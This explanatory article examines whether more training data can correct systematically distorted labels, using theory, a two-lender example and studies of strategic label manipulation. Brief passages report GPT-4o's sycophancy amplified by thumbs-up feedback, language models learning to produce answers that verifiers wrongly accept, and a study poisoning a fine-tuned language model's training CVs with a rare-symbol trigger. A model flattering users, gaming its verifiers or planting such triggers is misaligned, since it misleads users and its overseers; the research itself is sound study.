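# Whether more training data can fix models trained on systematically distorted labels

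## What are systematically distorted labels, and where do they come from?

Supervised learning is a kind of machine learning in which a model learns to predict answers from examples that already have them. Each example is a case, such as a loan application or an X-ray. The features are the information the model receives about the case, such as the applicant's income or the X-ray's pixels. The label is the answer, such as whether the loan was repaid or whether the X-ray shows a fracture. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model is then used on new cases that have no label yet.

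The true label is the correct answer for a case, and the observed label is the answer in the training data. Training uses only the observed label, so if a radiologist's report misses a broken wrist, the model is trained to treat that wrist as unbroken. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lists some ordinary reasons the two labels can differ: a coding mistake at data entry, a case that is hard even for an expert, or a dataset so large that its owner leaves the labelling to cheap crowd workers or an imperfect algorithm. These errors are usually called label noise, which is a little misleading because "noise" suggests something that averages out. Some label errors do average out, but others follow a pattern that a model can learn along with everything else.

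### Three kinds of error

Label errors can be sorted by the probability of the observed label given the true label and the features, P(observed | true, features). The type of error depends on which of the two changes that probability.

Suppose that typing mistakes reverse one X-ray label in twenty, whoever the patient is and whatever the scan shows. The probability of an error is then the same everywhere, and this is random label noise. (Where there are more than two possible labels, the standard version, as Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) give it in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, spreads the errors evenly. If a label is wrong with probability δ and there are K classes, each wrong class gets δ/(K − 1).)

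Suppose instead that the people reading the scans have the same 10% chance of missing each fracture and never report one that isn't there. The error then depends only on the true label, which makes it class-dependent noise. It can be described completely by a transition matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each observed label. Here the "fracture" row is 90% "fracture" and 10% "no fracture", and the "no fracture" row is 0% and 100%.

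Label distortion is systematic when the errors depend on the features of each case. For example, people labeling medical images might miss hairline fractures in elderly patients but catch nearly all other fractures. A single table of error rates can't describe this, because the rates differ between kinds of cases. Much of the technical literature calls this instance-dependent noise. Some papers, including *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), use an older statistical vocabulary in which random label noise is "completely at random", class-dependent noise is "at random" and systematic distortion is "not at random". The term "at random" is easy to misread because it describes noise that depends on the class.

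Real labeling errors tend to depend on the individual case, because some examples are easier to mistake for another class than others. Islam and colleagues lowered the contrast of a photograph of a dog until the fur and snout disappeared, which left a silhouette that could pass for a black cat. They also thickened the strokes of a handwritten 4 until the top closed and it looked like a 9.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied the errors people make when labelling images. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with known true labels. Three workers labelled each image, and a single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. The workers confused trucks with automobiles in roughly 25 to 30% of cases,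 far more often than other pairs. A transition matrix could represent that pattern. But when Wei and colleagues compared how labels flipped for images with different features, they found that the errors depended on the image as well as its class. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most algorithms of the time dealt only with errors that don't depend on the features, because feature-dependent errors are harder to model.

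These features may include which group a person belongs to. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, use the term label bias when the chance that the observed label is correct differs between groups. They add that nobody can tell from the data alone whether label bias is present. That also requires specifying what the label was supposed to measure, which depends on what the model is for.

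### Bias, variance and excess risk

Suppose 30% of the wrist scans at a hospital show a fracture, and the readers miss one fracture in three but never record one that isn't there. The recorded share will be around 20%. An estimate from 100 scans has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 scans has a standard error of 0.4 points. That scatter is variance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The gap between 20% and 30% is bias. If the hospital collects more scans from the same readers, the bias stays the same and the hospital becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

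Survey researchers and psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than computer scientists. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows their method of separating labelling errors by source, which may be the difficulty of the case, the labeller's stable tendencies, or passing slips from causes such as fatigue or distraction. Asking the same person again averages out the slips. Asking more people averages out their tendencies, provided they are biased in different directions. Neither helps with a case that leads nearly everyone to the same wrong answer.

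Even individual tendencies may not cancel out when there are few labellers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 15 trained raters' scores for mostly machine-written summaries of news articles. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe. When the analysis adjusted for each rater's tendencies, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of all the other models and the human-written summaries.

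A classifier's risk is the share of new cases on which it gets the true label wrong. Even the best possible classifier, which always picks the more likely true label given the features, has some risk, because two cases with identical features can have different true labels. The measure that matters is excess risk, which is a classifier's risk minus that of the best possible classifier. If the best possible classifier errs on 7% of cases and yours errs on 9%, your excess risk is two percentage points.

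The 7% comes from a simulation by Cannings and colleagues, which also shows that the learning method affects whether a bias remains. They drew points from two overlapping clouds, with one class nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Two of the three methods they tried performed well, particularly with large samples. The third, linear discriminant analysis, calculates a straight boundary from the average position and share of each class. It remained less accurate than the best possible classifier however much data it had. So even random errors can leave a bias if the method is badly suited to them.

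Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove an upper limit on the excess risk of about the simplest approach, which is to fit the observed labels as if they were all correct. The limit is the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so four times the data halves it. The other does not depend on the number of labels. An error floor is the part of the excess risk that actually remains however many labels of the same kind are added. A bias in the labels may or may not produce one.

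### Where the patterns come from

Some distortions come from mistakes that labellers share. Language models now do a good deal of labelling, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on the same thousand or so items. Together they provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The errors also leaned towards one label, with overuse of "contradiction" making up 51% of the confusions on those items, although it was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

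Annotators also make some of the same mistakes as each other. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a majority vote among the three workers reduced the error rate from about 18% to 9%. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the vote would have reduced it to about 6%. Shared mistakes can also come from prejudice. Li and colleagues point to several widely used collections of tweets in which annotators were more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it appeared to be in African American English. Adding more annotators with the same prejudice would only have confirmed those labels.

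Distorted labels can also come from using a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for what we want to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. But the US spends less on Black patients than on white patients because of unequal access to care, so even accurate cost records would be distorted labels for illness. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

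Incentives to misreport can also distort labels. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, pays private "Medicare Advantage" plans more for sicker members, and it judges sickness partly by the diagnosis codes that the plans submit. These plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar patients. MedPAC, the commission that reports to Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that the extra coding will add $22 billion to payments in 2026, even after the standard correction. A model trained to recognise illness from such records would therefore learn from labels that partly reflect the payment rules.

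It is hard to say how much of this is deliberate. MedPAC lists fuller documentation and fraud among the causes, and says that separating all the causes is often impossible. *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, a Justice Department press release from January 2026, reports the government's allegation that Kaiser, a large healthcare consortium, pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after visits, sometimes more than a year later, and tied bonuses to the results. The settlement involved no finding of liability. Distortion is strategic when the distorter gains from its effect on a model or a decision, and a strategic distorter can react to whatever the modeller does next.

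### Preferences and verdicts are labels too

Large language models learn from a different kind of label in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The observed label is the preference, and the true label is which answer was really better, where there is a fact of the matter. The two can differ systematically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that longer answers look more helpful and that a fluent wrong answer may beat a correct one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses another problem, which is that labellers can also have reasons to misstate their preferences to steer the model.

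In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. One of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the sycophancy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, called a verifier. In the usual procedure, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes it, the language model produces several answers to a problem, and the verifier scores each 1 or 0 by comparing it with an answer key or running the program against tests. This score is the observed label. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. A false positive is a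 wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects, as when a text-matching checker rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". An audit cited in the paper tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

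The same distinction, based on probability, applies to verifiers that check a language model's answers. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if its probability depends on nothing about the problem or the answer except whether the answer is right. They call it systematic if the probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A large difference from the X-rays is that the language model writes the answers itself, so it can learn to produce the ones that the verifier wrongly accepts.

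### Two lenders

A small example will be useful from here on. A lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay, and it knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to. Group A makes up 90% of applicants, and 90% of them repay. Group B makes up the other 10%, and 80% of them repay. Out of 1,000 applicants, 810 in group A and 80 in group B repay, and 110 default. Because most applicants in both groups repay, the best possible classifier predicts repayment for everybody and is wrong about the 110 who default. Its risk, or error rate, is 11%, and another classifier's excess risk is the amount by which its risk exceeds 11%.

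World one has random label noise. A fault in the records flips each label with a probability of 20%, regardless of the borrower's group or what the borrower did, so about 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

In world two, staff record 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters and get every other label right, so 48 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, or 4.8%. This distortion is systematic because a borrower who repaid has a 0.6 probability of being recorded as a defaulter in group B and zero in group A, whether the staff act from carelessness, prejudice or self-interest.

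The share of wrong labels is less than a quarter as large in world two as in world one. If each lender received a hundred times as many records, kept in the same way as the old ones, whose model would improve?

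## When does more data wash out wrong labels, and when can it not?

In world one, a fault flips one label in five at random. Group A's records then show repayment for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of borrowers, because 80% of the repayers keep their label and 20% of the defaulters are wrongly recorded as repaying. For group B, the figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Both figures are too low, but they are above 50%, so a model that predicts the more likely recorded outcome will predict repayment for everybody, which is still the best possible classifier.

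In world two, staff record 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters. Group A's recorded repayment rate is still 90%, but group B's is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%. The model therefore predicts default for group B and is wrong about the 80% who repay, whereas predicting repayment would be wrong about only the 20% who don't. Because group B makes up a tenth of applicants, this raises the overall risk by 6 percentage points, from 11% to 17%. More records from the same staff will make the estimate of the 32% more precise but won't bring it closer to the true rate of 80%.

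To see the effect of sample size, suppose the model takes a majority vote over its group B labels. The table shows how often the vote favours repayment, which is the right answer in both worlds.

| Group B labels | World one (68% recorded as repaid) | World two (32% recorded as repaid) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 5 | 81% | 19% |
| 25 | 97% | 3% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

(The columns mirror each other only because 68 and 32 happen to add up to 100.)

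With 1,000 records, about 100 of them from group B, the first lender's model is almost certainly right and the second lender's is almost certainly wrong, so a hundred times as many records would change little for either. With only five labels from group B, the second lender still has a 19% chance of learning the right rule by luck, and its expected excess risk is about 4.9 percentage points. As records accumulate, that chance disappears and the excess risk rises to 6 points.

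### Why random flips cancel

Cannings and colleagues include a short proof that covers world one. Suppose a fault flips every label with probability ρ, and a classifier has true risk R. The classifier disagrees with an observed label if it is right and the fault flipped the label, or if it is wrong and the fault left the label alone. The rate of disagreement is therefore

ρ(1 − R) + (1 − ρ)R = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R.

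As long as ρ is below one half, a classifier with a lower true risk also disagrees less with the noisy labels. In world one, "predict repayment for everybody" has a true risk of 11% and disagrees with 26.6% of the records, while "reject group B" has a true risk of 17% and disagrees with 30.2%. The noise raises both error rates but keeps the rules in the right order. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this preserved order as the reason a learner can pick the rule with the fewest apparent mistakes, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

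Random noise still increases the amount of data needed. It has narrowed the gap between the two rules from 6 percentage points to 3.6, and a narrower gap takes more data to detect. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped. Flipping 20% of labels multiplies the number needed by about 2.8, flipping 40% by 25, and flipping 49% by 2,500, while at 50% the labels carry no information.

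In world two the order of the rules is reversed. "Predict repayment for everybody" disagrees with 15.8% of the records, while "reject group B" disagrees with only 12.2%. Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training. If the same staff labelled those records, the worse rule will score 87.8% accuracy and the best one 84.2%, so the lender will choose the worse rule.

### Relative signal strength

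Zhu and colleagues measure how much the observed labels reveal about the right answer for each kind of case. They call the measure relative signal strength. For two classes, let p(x) be the probability that the true label is positive for a case with features x, and let q(x) be the probability that the observed label is positive. Then

relative signal strength at x = max{ (q(x) − ½) / (p(x) − ½), 0 }.

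The denominator is how far the true labels are from an even split, and the numerator is how far the observed labels are from an even split in the same direction. If the observed labels favor the opposite side, the ratio is negative and the formula replaces it with zero.

In world one, the relative signal strength is (0.74 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6 for group A and (0.68 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 for group B. Random label noise gives the same value, 1 − 2ρ, everywhere. In world two, group A's relative signal strength is 1 because staff record that group correctly. Group B's ratio is (0.32 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = −0.6, which is negative, so its relative signal strength is zero.

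With more than two classes, the formula divides the top class's lead over each other class in the observed labels by the same lead in the true labels, and takes the smallest ratio. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the true label is certainly class two, but the observed labels split 30%, 60% and 10% among three classes. Class two's lead over class one shrinks from 100 percentage points to 30, so the relative signal strength is 0.3.

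Relative signal strength can also exceed 1. If staff recorded every group B borrower as having repaid, a fifth of that group's labels would be wrong, but the value would be 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. The right prediction would be easier to learn from these labels than from perfect ones, so the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

### The error floor

Zhu and colleagues use this measure to prove a limit on every possible learning method. They consider all problems in which the relative signal strength exceeds some level κ for at least a share 1 − ε of cases. The remaining share, at most ε, can be as misleading as you like. For any method that learns from n observed labels in K classes, the worst-case excess risk is at least

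((K − 1)/K) × ε + a constant × (1/κ) × √(1/n).

A weaker signal (a smaller κ) makes the second term larger. The first term doesn't contain n, so it is an error floor.

Their upper limit for training that ignores the noise nearly matches this. It is ε plus a term that shrinks roughly as (1/κ)√(V/n), where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The proof assumes that the family includes the best possible classifier for the observed labels. So training that ignores the noise comes close to the best guarantee possible without further information or assumptions.

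For the second lender, K is 2 and ε is 0.1, so the floor must be between 5 and 10 percentage points, and it is actually 6.

The theorem's floor of at least 5 points is a worst case, meaning that each learning method does that badly on at least one problem in the family. Other problems with a misleading region can have a lower floor. For example, if group B's true repayment rate were 55%, the same staff would still reverse the prediction, but the reversal would add only 1 percentage point to the overall error rate, because repayment and default would be almost equally likely.

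### Two worlds with the same data

The proof of the floor needs only one kind of case. Suppose it makes up a share ε of all cases, and its observed label is always "class 1". Its true label could be any of the K classes, and the training data would be identical whichever it was. Any answer a method gives for these cases is wrong for K − 1 of the K possible true labels. The method's excess risk, averaged over all K possibilities, is therefore at least ((K − 1)/K) × ε, so it must be at least that high for one of them. A larger sample can't help, because every additional record is equally likely under all K possibilities.

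The lenders show the same thing. Suppose an honest lender keeps perfect records, and its group B borrowers really do repay only 32% of the time. Its files look exactly like those in world two, with 90% repayment in group A and 32% in group B. But the right prediction for group B is default for the honest lender and repayment in world two. A method that uses only the files must treat the two lenders alike. Always predicting default for group B adds 6 points of excess risk in world two, and always predicting repayment adds 3.6 points for the honest lender. Choosing at random, with a 62.5% chance of predicting repayment, minimizes the worst-case expected excess risk, which is then 2.25 points for either lender.

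Diochnos calls this style of proof the method of induced distributions, and illustrates it with a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can replace whole examples, features included. Concentrating the errors does far more damage than spreading them around, so the adversary picks one rare kind of case, a share ε of the total, and inserts copies of it with the wrong label until right and wrong labels for it are equally common. That takes a corruption rate of only ε/(1 + ε). A learner can therefore get its error below 10% only if the corruption rate is below about 9.1%. By contrast, learning succeeds at any corruption rate below one half if chance decides which examples the adversary may touch, the adversary can alter only their labels, and the true labels follow a fixed rule that the learner can represent.

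Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, relate the floor to the amount of noise. Let ρ now be an upper limit, for every case, on the sum of the probability of flipping a positive label and the probability of flipping a negative one. If the errors can depend on the features in any way within this limit, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least ρ/16, whatever the sample size.

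Their proof uses cases that are always positive, cases that are always negative, and ambiguous cases that lean positive in one world and negative in the other. With ρ = 0.5, the true chance that an ambiguous case is positive is two thirds in the first world and one third in the second. A quarter of the ambiguous cases' positive labels flip in the first world, and a quarter of their negative labels flip in the second. The observed labels for these cases therefore split evenly in both worlds, so the learner can only guess which way they lean.

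Im and Grigas also prove that noise-ignorant training has an excess risk of at most 3ρ plus a vanishing term, so the lower and upper limits on the floor are both proportional to ρ. In world two, where ρ is 0.6, the lower limit is 3.75 percentage points and the upper limit is 180, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Zhu and colleagues' limits are more informative because they depend on where the errors fall.

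Im and Grigas's construction includes cases whose true label is certain, which researchers call anchor points. Anchor points are valuable when the noise depends only on the class, because the error rate at an anchor point is then the error rate throughout its class. In this construction the errors also depend on the features, so the anchor points give no information about the ambiguous case.

Without such structure, even class-dependent noise allows several explanations of the same data, as *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) demonstrates. Suppose some of the wrist scans labelled "fracture" look perfectly healthy. The readers may have mislabelled some healthy wrists, or the labels may be right and some real fractures just don't show up on the scan. Both explanations can fit the data exactly, but they imply different error rates. *MIND*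 (2026) avoids the equivalent problem for systematic distortion by assuming that the errors follow a limited number of recurring patterns, each with its own transition matrix and its own region of cases where it appears unmixed with the others. If that assumption holds, the error rates have a unique solution, but collecting more labels doesn't make the assumption any more likely to hold.

### When the best classifier survives

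More data can overcome some systematic distortion. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) study label errors whose probability depends on the case but not on its true label. If that probability is below one half for every case, the best classifier for the observed labels is also the best for the true ones. They also prove that a classifier's excess risk on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess risk on the observed labels, where ρ_max is the highest error probability for any case.

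Suppose an office mixes up group B's paperwork and flips 45% of its labels, for repayers and defaulters alike, but keeps group A's records perfectly. The errors follow a pattern, and 45 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, close to the 48 in world two. But group B's recorded repayment rate is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 53%, which is still above 50%, so the majority label is still correct. The relative signal strength is only 0.1, so learning is slow. A majority vote over 101 group B labels is right about 73% of the time, while a vote over 10,000 is almost always right, so this lender would benefit from a hundred times as many records.

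More data washes out this lender's errors because they affect repayers and defaulters equally. In world two, the errors all go one way. For such lopsided errors, Cannings and colleagues give an exact limit on how far the two error rates at a case may differ before the best prediction changes. The limit is smaller when the true probabilities are close to even, and when the total noise is high. For group B, the best prediction changes once staff misrecord more than 37.5% of repayers. If they misrecord 37%, the records show slightly more than 50% repayment and the excess risk falls to zero with enough data. If they misrecord 38%, the excess risk tends to the full 6 points.

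Class-dependent noise can also make the wrong label the more common one for some cases. At the hospital whose readers miss one fracture in three and never report one that isn't there, a model trained on the records will call a fracture only when the true chance exceeds 75%, since two thirds of 75% is 50%. It will clear patients whose chance is between 50% and 75%, even though they are more likely than not to have a fracture. The error that more data can't remove depends on how many patients are in that range, and it may be tiny if most scans are clear one way or the other.

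Zhu and colleagues extend these conditions to any number of classes. If the features fully determine the true label, wrong labels don't change the best classifier as long as the right label is more common than any single wrong one, for every kind of case and every true class. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong. If the features don't fully determine the true label, this is guaranteed for every possible problem only if the errors for each case are spread evenly across all the wrong classes. The same share of labels can then be wrong, but human errors are rarely spread so evenly.

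How often real labels meet these conditions is an empirical question. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the misleading region covered at most about 4% of cases in a version of CIFAR-10 where 40% of the labels were wrong. That is encouraging for image labels, but it is weak evidence about loan decisions made by staff with a grudge. Distorted labels create posterior drift when they change the label probabilities but not the cases. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) points out that several earlier analyses of this drift assume that the best decision rule stays the same, which excludes world two from the start.

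### The learning method matters too

Even if label noise doesn't change which classifier is best, the learning method still has to find it. Cannings and colleagues' proofs explain why linear discriminant analysis fell short in their simulation while nearest neighbours and support vector machines did well.

The nearest-neighbour method classifies a new case by a majority vote among the k most similar training cases. As the dataset grows, k should also grow, but more slowly, so that the neighbours become both more numerous and more similar to the new case. The vote then settles on the more likely observed label for such cases, much like the votes over group B's records. If that is also the more likely true label, the excess risk goes to zero. A support vector machine draws a boundary that separates the two classes by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for cases on the wrong side.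 The version in the proof can draw a boundary of almost any shape, and it succeeds if the features stay within a bounded range and the penalty on complicated boundaries is reduced at the right rate.

Even when more data eventually washes out label errors, a model trained on noisy labels can be less accurate than one trained on the same number of clean labels. Under Cannings and colleagues' smoothness conditions, with five features and 30% of labels flipped at random, the nearest-neighbour method's excess risk in large samples is about 2.3 times what it would be with clean labels and the same number of cases, though both shrink to zero as the data grows. Some kinds of noise improve the method by pushing the labels of borderline cases towards the likelier answer, which is the same effect as a relative signal strength above 1.

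Linear discriminant analysis usually fails because it relies on each class's average position and share of the data, rather than on counting votes. Random flips distort both the average and the share. In the simulation, the rare class makes up 10% of cases but appears to make up 34%. About four in five of the points labelled as the rare class belong to the common class, and they pull the rare class's apparent average towards that of the common class.

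Cannings and colleagues prove that the resulting boundary is parallel to the right one but almost always in the wrong place. With the simulation's numbers, their formula gives a long-run risk of about 8.6%, against 7.0% for the best possible classifier. The gap is wider on the rare class, where the classifier misses about 85% of cases and the best one misses 54%. If the two classes are equally common, the distortions cancel out and the boundary ends up in the right place. Otherwise, for each noise rate, the boundary is right at only one distance between the clouds.

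Boosting, which builds a classifier out of many simple rules, has a similar history. As Menon and colleagues recount, Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that random label noise can make a common family of boosting methods little better than guessing. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) describes a version that avoids this. Its error bound includes a term for how much the probability of a wrong label varies between cases and classes. That term is zero when the noise is uniform and symmetric, and such noise has no effect on the method's error if the training set is large enough, though uneven noise still affects it.

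An error floor can come from the labels or from the method, and the two need different remedies. A lender in world one with a badly suited method could fix the problem by switching methods. The lender in world two would get the same wrong answer from every good method it tried on the same records.

### Probabilities and rankings fail sooner

Most lenders want to know the probability of repayment, not just whether repayment is more likely than default, because a default costs them more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose a lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 85%. It should lend to group A, where 90% repay, and refuse group B, where 80% do. In world one the recorded rates are 74% and 68%, so a lender that trusts its model will refuse everybody. More data will make the estimates of those recorded rates more precise, but the lender will still wrongly refuse group A.

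Menon and colleagues show that if a label flips with probability f(x), regardless of its true class, then a true probability above a cut-off t corresponds to an observed probability above t + f(x)(1 − 2t). When t is one half, the correction is zero, so the more likely class stays the same. For any other cut-off, the lender needs to know the error rate. Here the right cut-off on the observed scale is 0.85 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.7) = 71%, which correctly separates 74% from 68%. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives a similar linear relationship for two classes when the noise depends only on the class. The observed probability equals the true one multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, plus the rate at which the other class turns into this one, so anyone who knows both rates can calculate the true probability from the observed one.

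Rankings are an intermediate case. Random noise preserves the order of the groups, as the 74% and 68% show, but noise that varies with the features may not. If an office flipped 45% of group A's labels and recorded all of group B's correctly, the records would show 54% repayment for A and 80% for B. Predicting repayment for everybody would still be right, but a lender with money for only half its applicants would choose group B first, even though group A repays more often.

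Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking survives if errors are most likely for the most ambiguous cases and become rarer as the true answer becomes clearer, provided the two classes' error rates also meet a condition on how they differ. In a simulation with 5,000 artificial cases and errors of this sort, they recovered the true classes with 99.46% accuracy. This error pattern is fairly believable for honest human labelling. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) similarly describes crowd workers as agreeing on typical examples and giving nearly random labels close to the boundary. The pattern is much less believable for world two, where staff misrecord people who plainly repaid.

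### What unlimited data is worth

*Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) closes a gap between the best known upper and lower limits on how fast excess risk falls with more data when only a limited share of cases have nearly even label probabilities. Apart from a term for the required confidence, the shrinking part of the excess risk is proportional to (d/n)^(1/(2 − α)), where d measures the flexibility of the classifiers, n is the number of training examples, and α rises from 0 to 1 as borderline cases become rarer. Halving this part takes four times the data at α = 0 and twice the data at α = 1. The result is useful to the lender in world one but not in world two, because there the best classifier for the observed labels is the wrong target and a faster method only reaches it sooner.

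Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, put a cap on what the distorted data can contribute. They study learning from n examples of the problem that matters and m examples from a related source, and distorted labels are one such source. In their model the source's boundary may be tilted relative to the true one. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable worst-case excess risk is

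1 / [n + s²/(1/m + τ²)],

where s is the strength of the source's signal in the right direction and τ is the largest possible tilt. The second part of the bracket is the number of true examples that the source is worth. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, then 100 source examples are worth about 12 true ones, 10,000 are worth about 25, and a million are still worth about 25.

The cap is s²/τ², and it exists for the same reason as the floor. With enough source data, the learner knows the source's boundary exactly, but that boundary is compatible with several possible true boundaries. If there is no tilt, the cap disappears and each extra source example keeps its value. If there is some tilt, only examples with true labels can reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is a reason to collect a small trusted set.

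These theorems all assume that the process that produces the labels stays the same as data accumulates, which isn't true when earlier models label the data for later ones. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a learner that repeatedly minimises its disagreements with a mixture of natural labels and labels from its own previous versions. Suppose one kind of case is expected to appear once in the first sample. There is about a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all, and the first model then has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, later models train on wrong labels for that case and repeat the mistake until correct natural labels outnumber the wrong ones. The difference between the two counts behaves like a biased random walk, and there is a positive probability that the correct labels never outnumber the wrong ones. The original labels in this example were all correct. The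 error came from a gap in the first sample, and the additional data preserved it.

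## What changes when people distort labels on purpose?

The staff in world two misrecord 60% of group B's repayers, whatever the lender does with the records. Suppose instead that they want the lender to reject group B, perhaps because a rival pays them for it. They can then choose which records to falsify and how many, and they need to misrecord fewer than 60% of the repayers. Falsifying 31 records in every 1,000 would be enough to reverse the model's prediction for the group.

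The staff can also react to what the lender does. Suppose the lender discovers the 60% figure and divides group B's recorded repayment rate by 0.4, which turns 32% back into 80%. This correction keeps working if the error rate stays fixed, and more records make it more precise. But if the staff hear about it and raise their misrecording rate to 80%, the recorded repayment rate falls to 16%, the correction turns that into 40%, and the model rejects group B again.

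When people distort labels on purpose, the worst possible placement of errors becomes much more likely, because someone is looking for it. The error floor doesn't rise, because it already allows for that placement.

### Changing the case or changing the answer

Most research on strategic behaviour in machine learning is about features. In strategic classification, people know or guess a decision rule and alter their own features to get a better result. For example, a loan applicant might open extra bank accounts because the model treats them as a good sign. The lender still finds out who repaid, so retraining on those outcomes can teach the model that extra accounts are now weak evidence of repayment (though applicants may then change something else). The staff in world two leave the features alone and change the labels, which training treats as correct, so retraining makes things worse.

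More data can defeat strategic reporting if there is something the reporter can't fake. *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019) gives the example of a university that wants to hire an applied researcher and judges candidates only by where they publish. Half of the applied candidate's ideas have both applied and theoretical value, 40% are purely applied and 10% are purely theoretical. A theorist who also wants the job has the same share of mixed ideas, but 40% of his are purely theoretical and 10% purely applied. If both send everything to a conference that accepts all kinds of work, the university can never tell them apart. But an applied conference rejects purely theoretical ideas, so the applied candidate can publish 90% of her ideas there and the theorist at most 60% of his.

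The gap of 0.3 matters because the number of samples needed to tell two types apart grows as 1/ε², where ε is the gap that remains when both types report as cleverly as they can. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, and if the gap is zero, no number of samples is enough. The staff in world two can rewrite any repayment record, so the gap between them and the honest lender is zero.

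### How few people it takes

In strategic classification, each person responds alone to a finished rule. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study people who coordinate to change the rule by changing its training data. They fine-tuned a small language model on 25,000 of 29,783 CVs from a platform for freelancers to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. They simulated a group of freelancers who inserted a rare dash-like symbol after every twentieth word of their CVs and changed their labels to a chosen skill. They then tested whether the model would assign that skill to any CV containing the symbol.

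The group succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. Freelancers may not be able to change their labels, so Hardt and colleagues also tried a version in which participants already had the chosen label and changed only their text. This needed about 10% of the CVs with that label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. It reliably got the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but not to the top.

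A lower limit on the group's success explains why so few are enough. Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of ordinary cases that carry the signal anyway. Let Δ be how far the chosen label trails the most likely one on such cases, and ε how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for the data it receives. The chance that adding the signal to an ordinary case produces the chosen label is at least

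1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε).

If the group has 125 of the 25,000 CVs, the symbol appears in one ordinary CV in 10,000, and the classifier learns perfectly, the chance is at least 98%, even if Δ takes its largest value of 1. The group only has to outnumber the two or three other freelancers whose CVs happen to contain the symbol, not all 24,875.

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so adding data doesn't change the result if the share of manipulated CVs stays the same. If the number of honest CVs grew a hundredfold and the group stayed the same size, about 250 honest CVs would contain the symbol, and they could outweigh the group's 125. But if honest CVs never contain the symbol, adding more of them can't dilute the signal.

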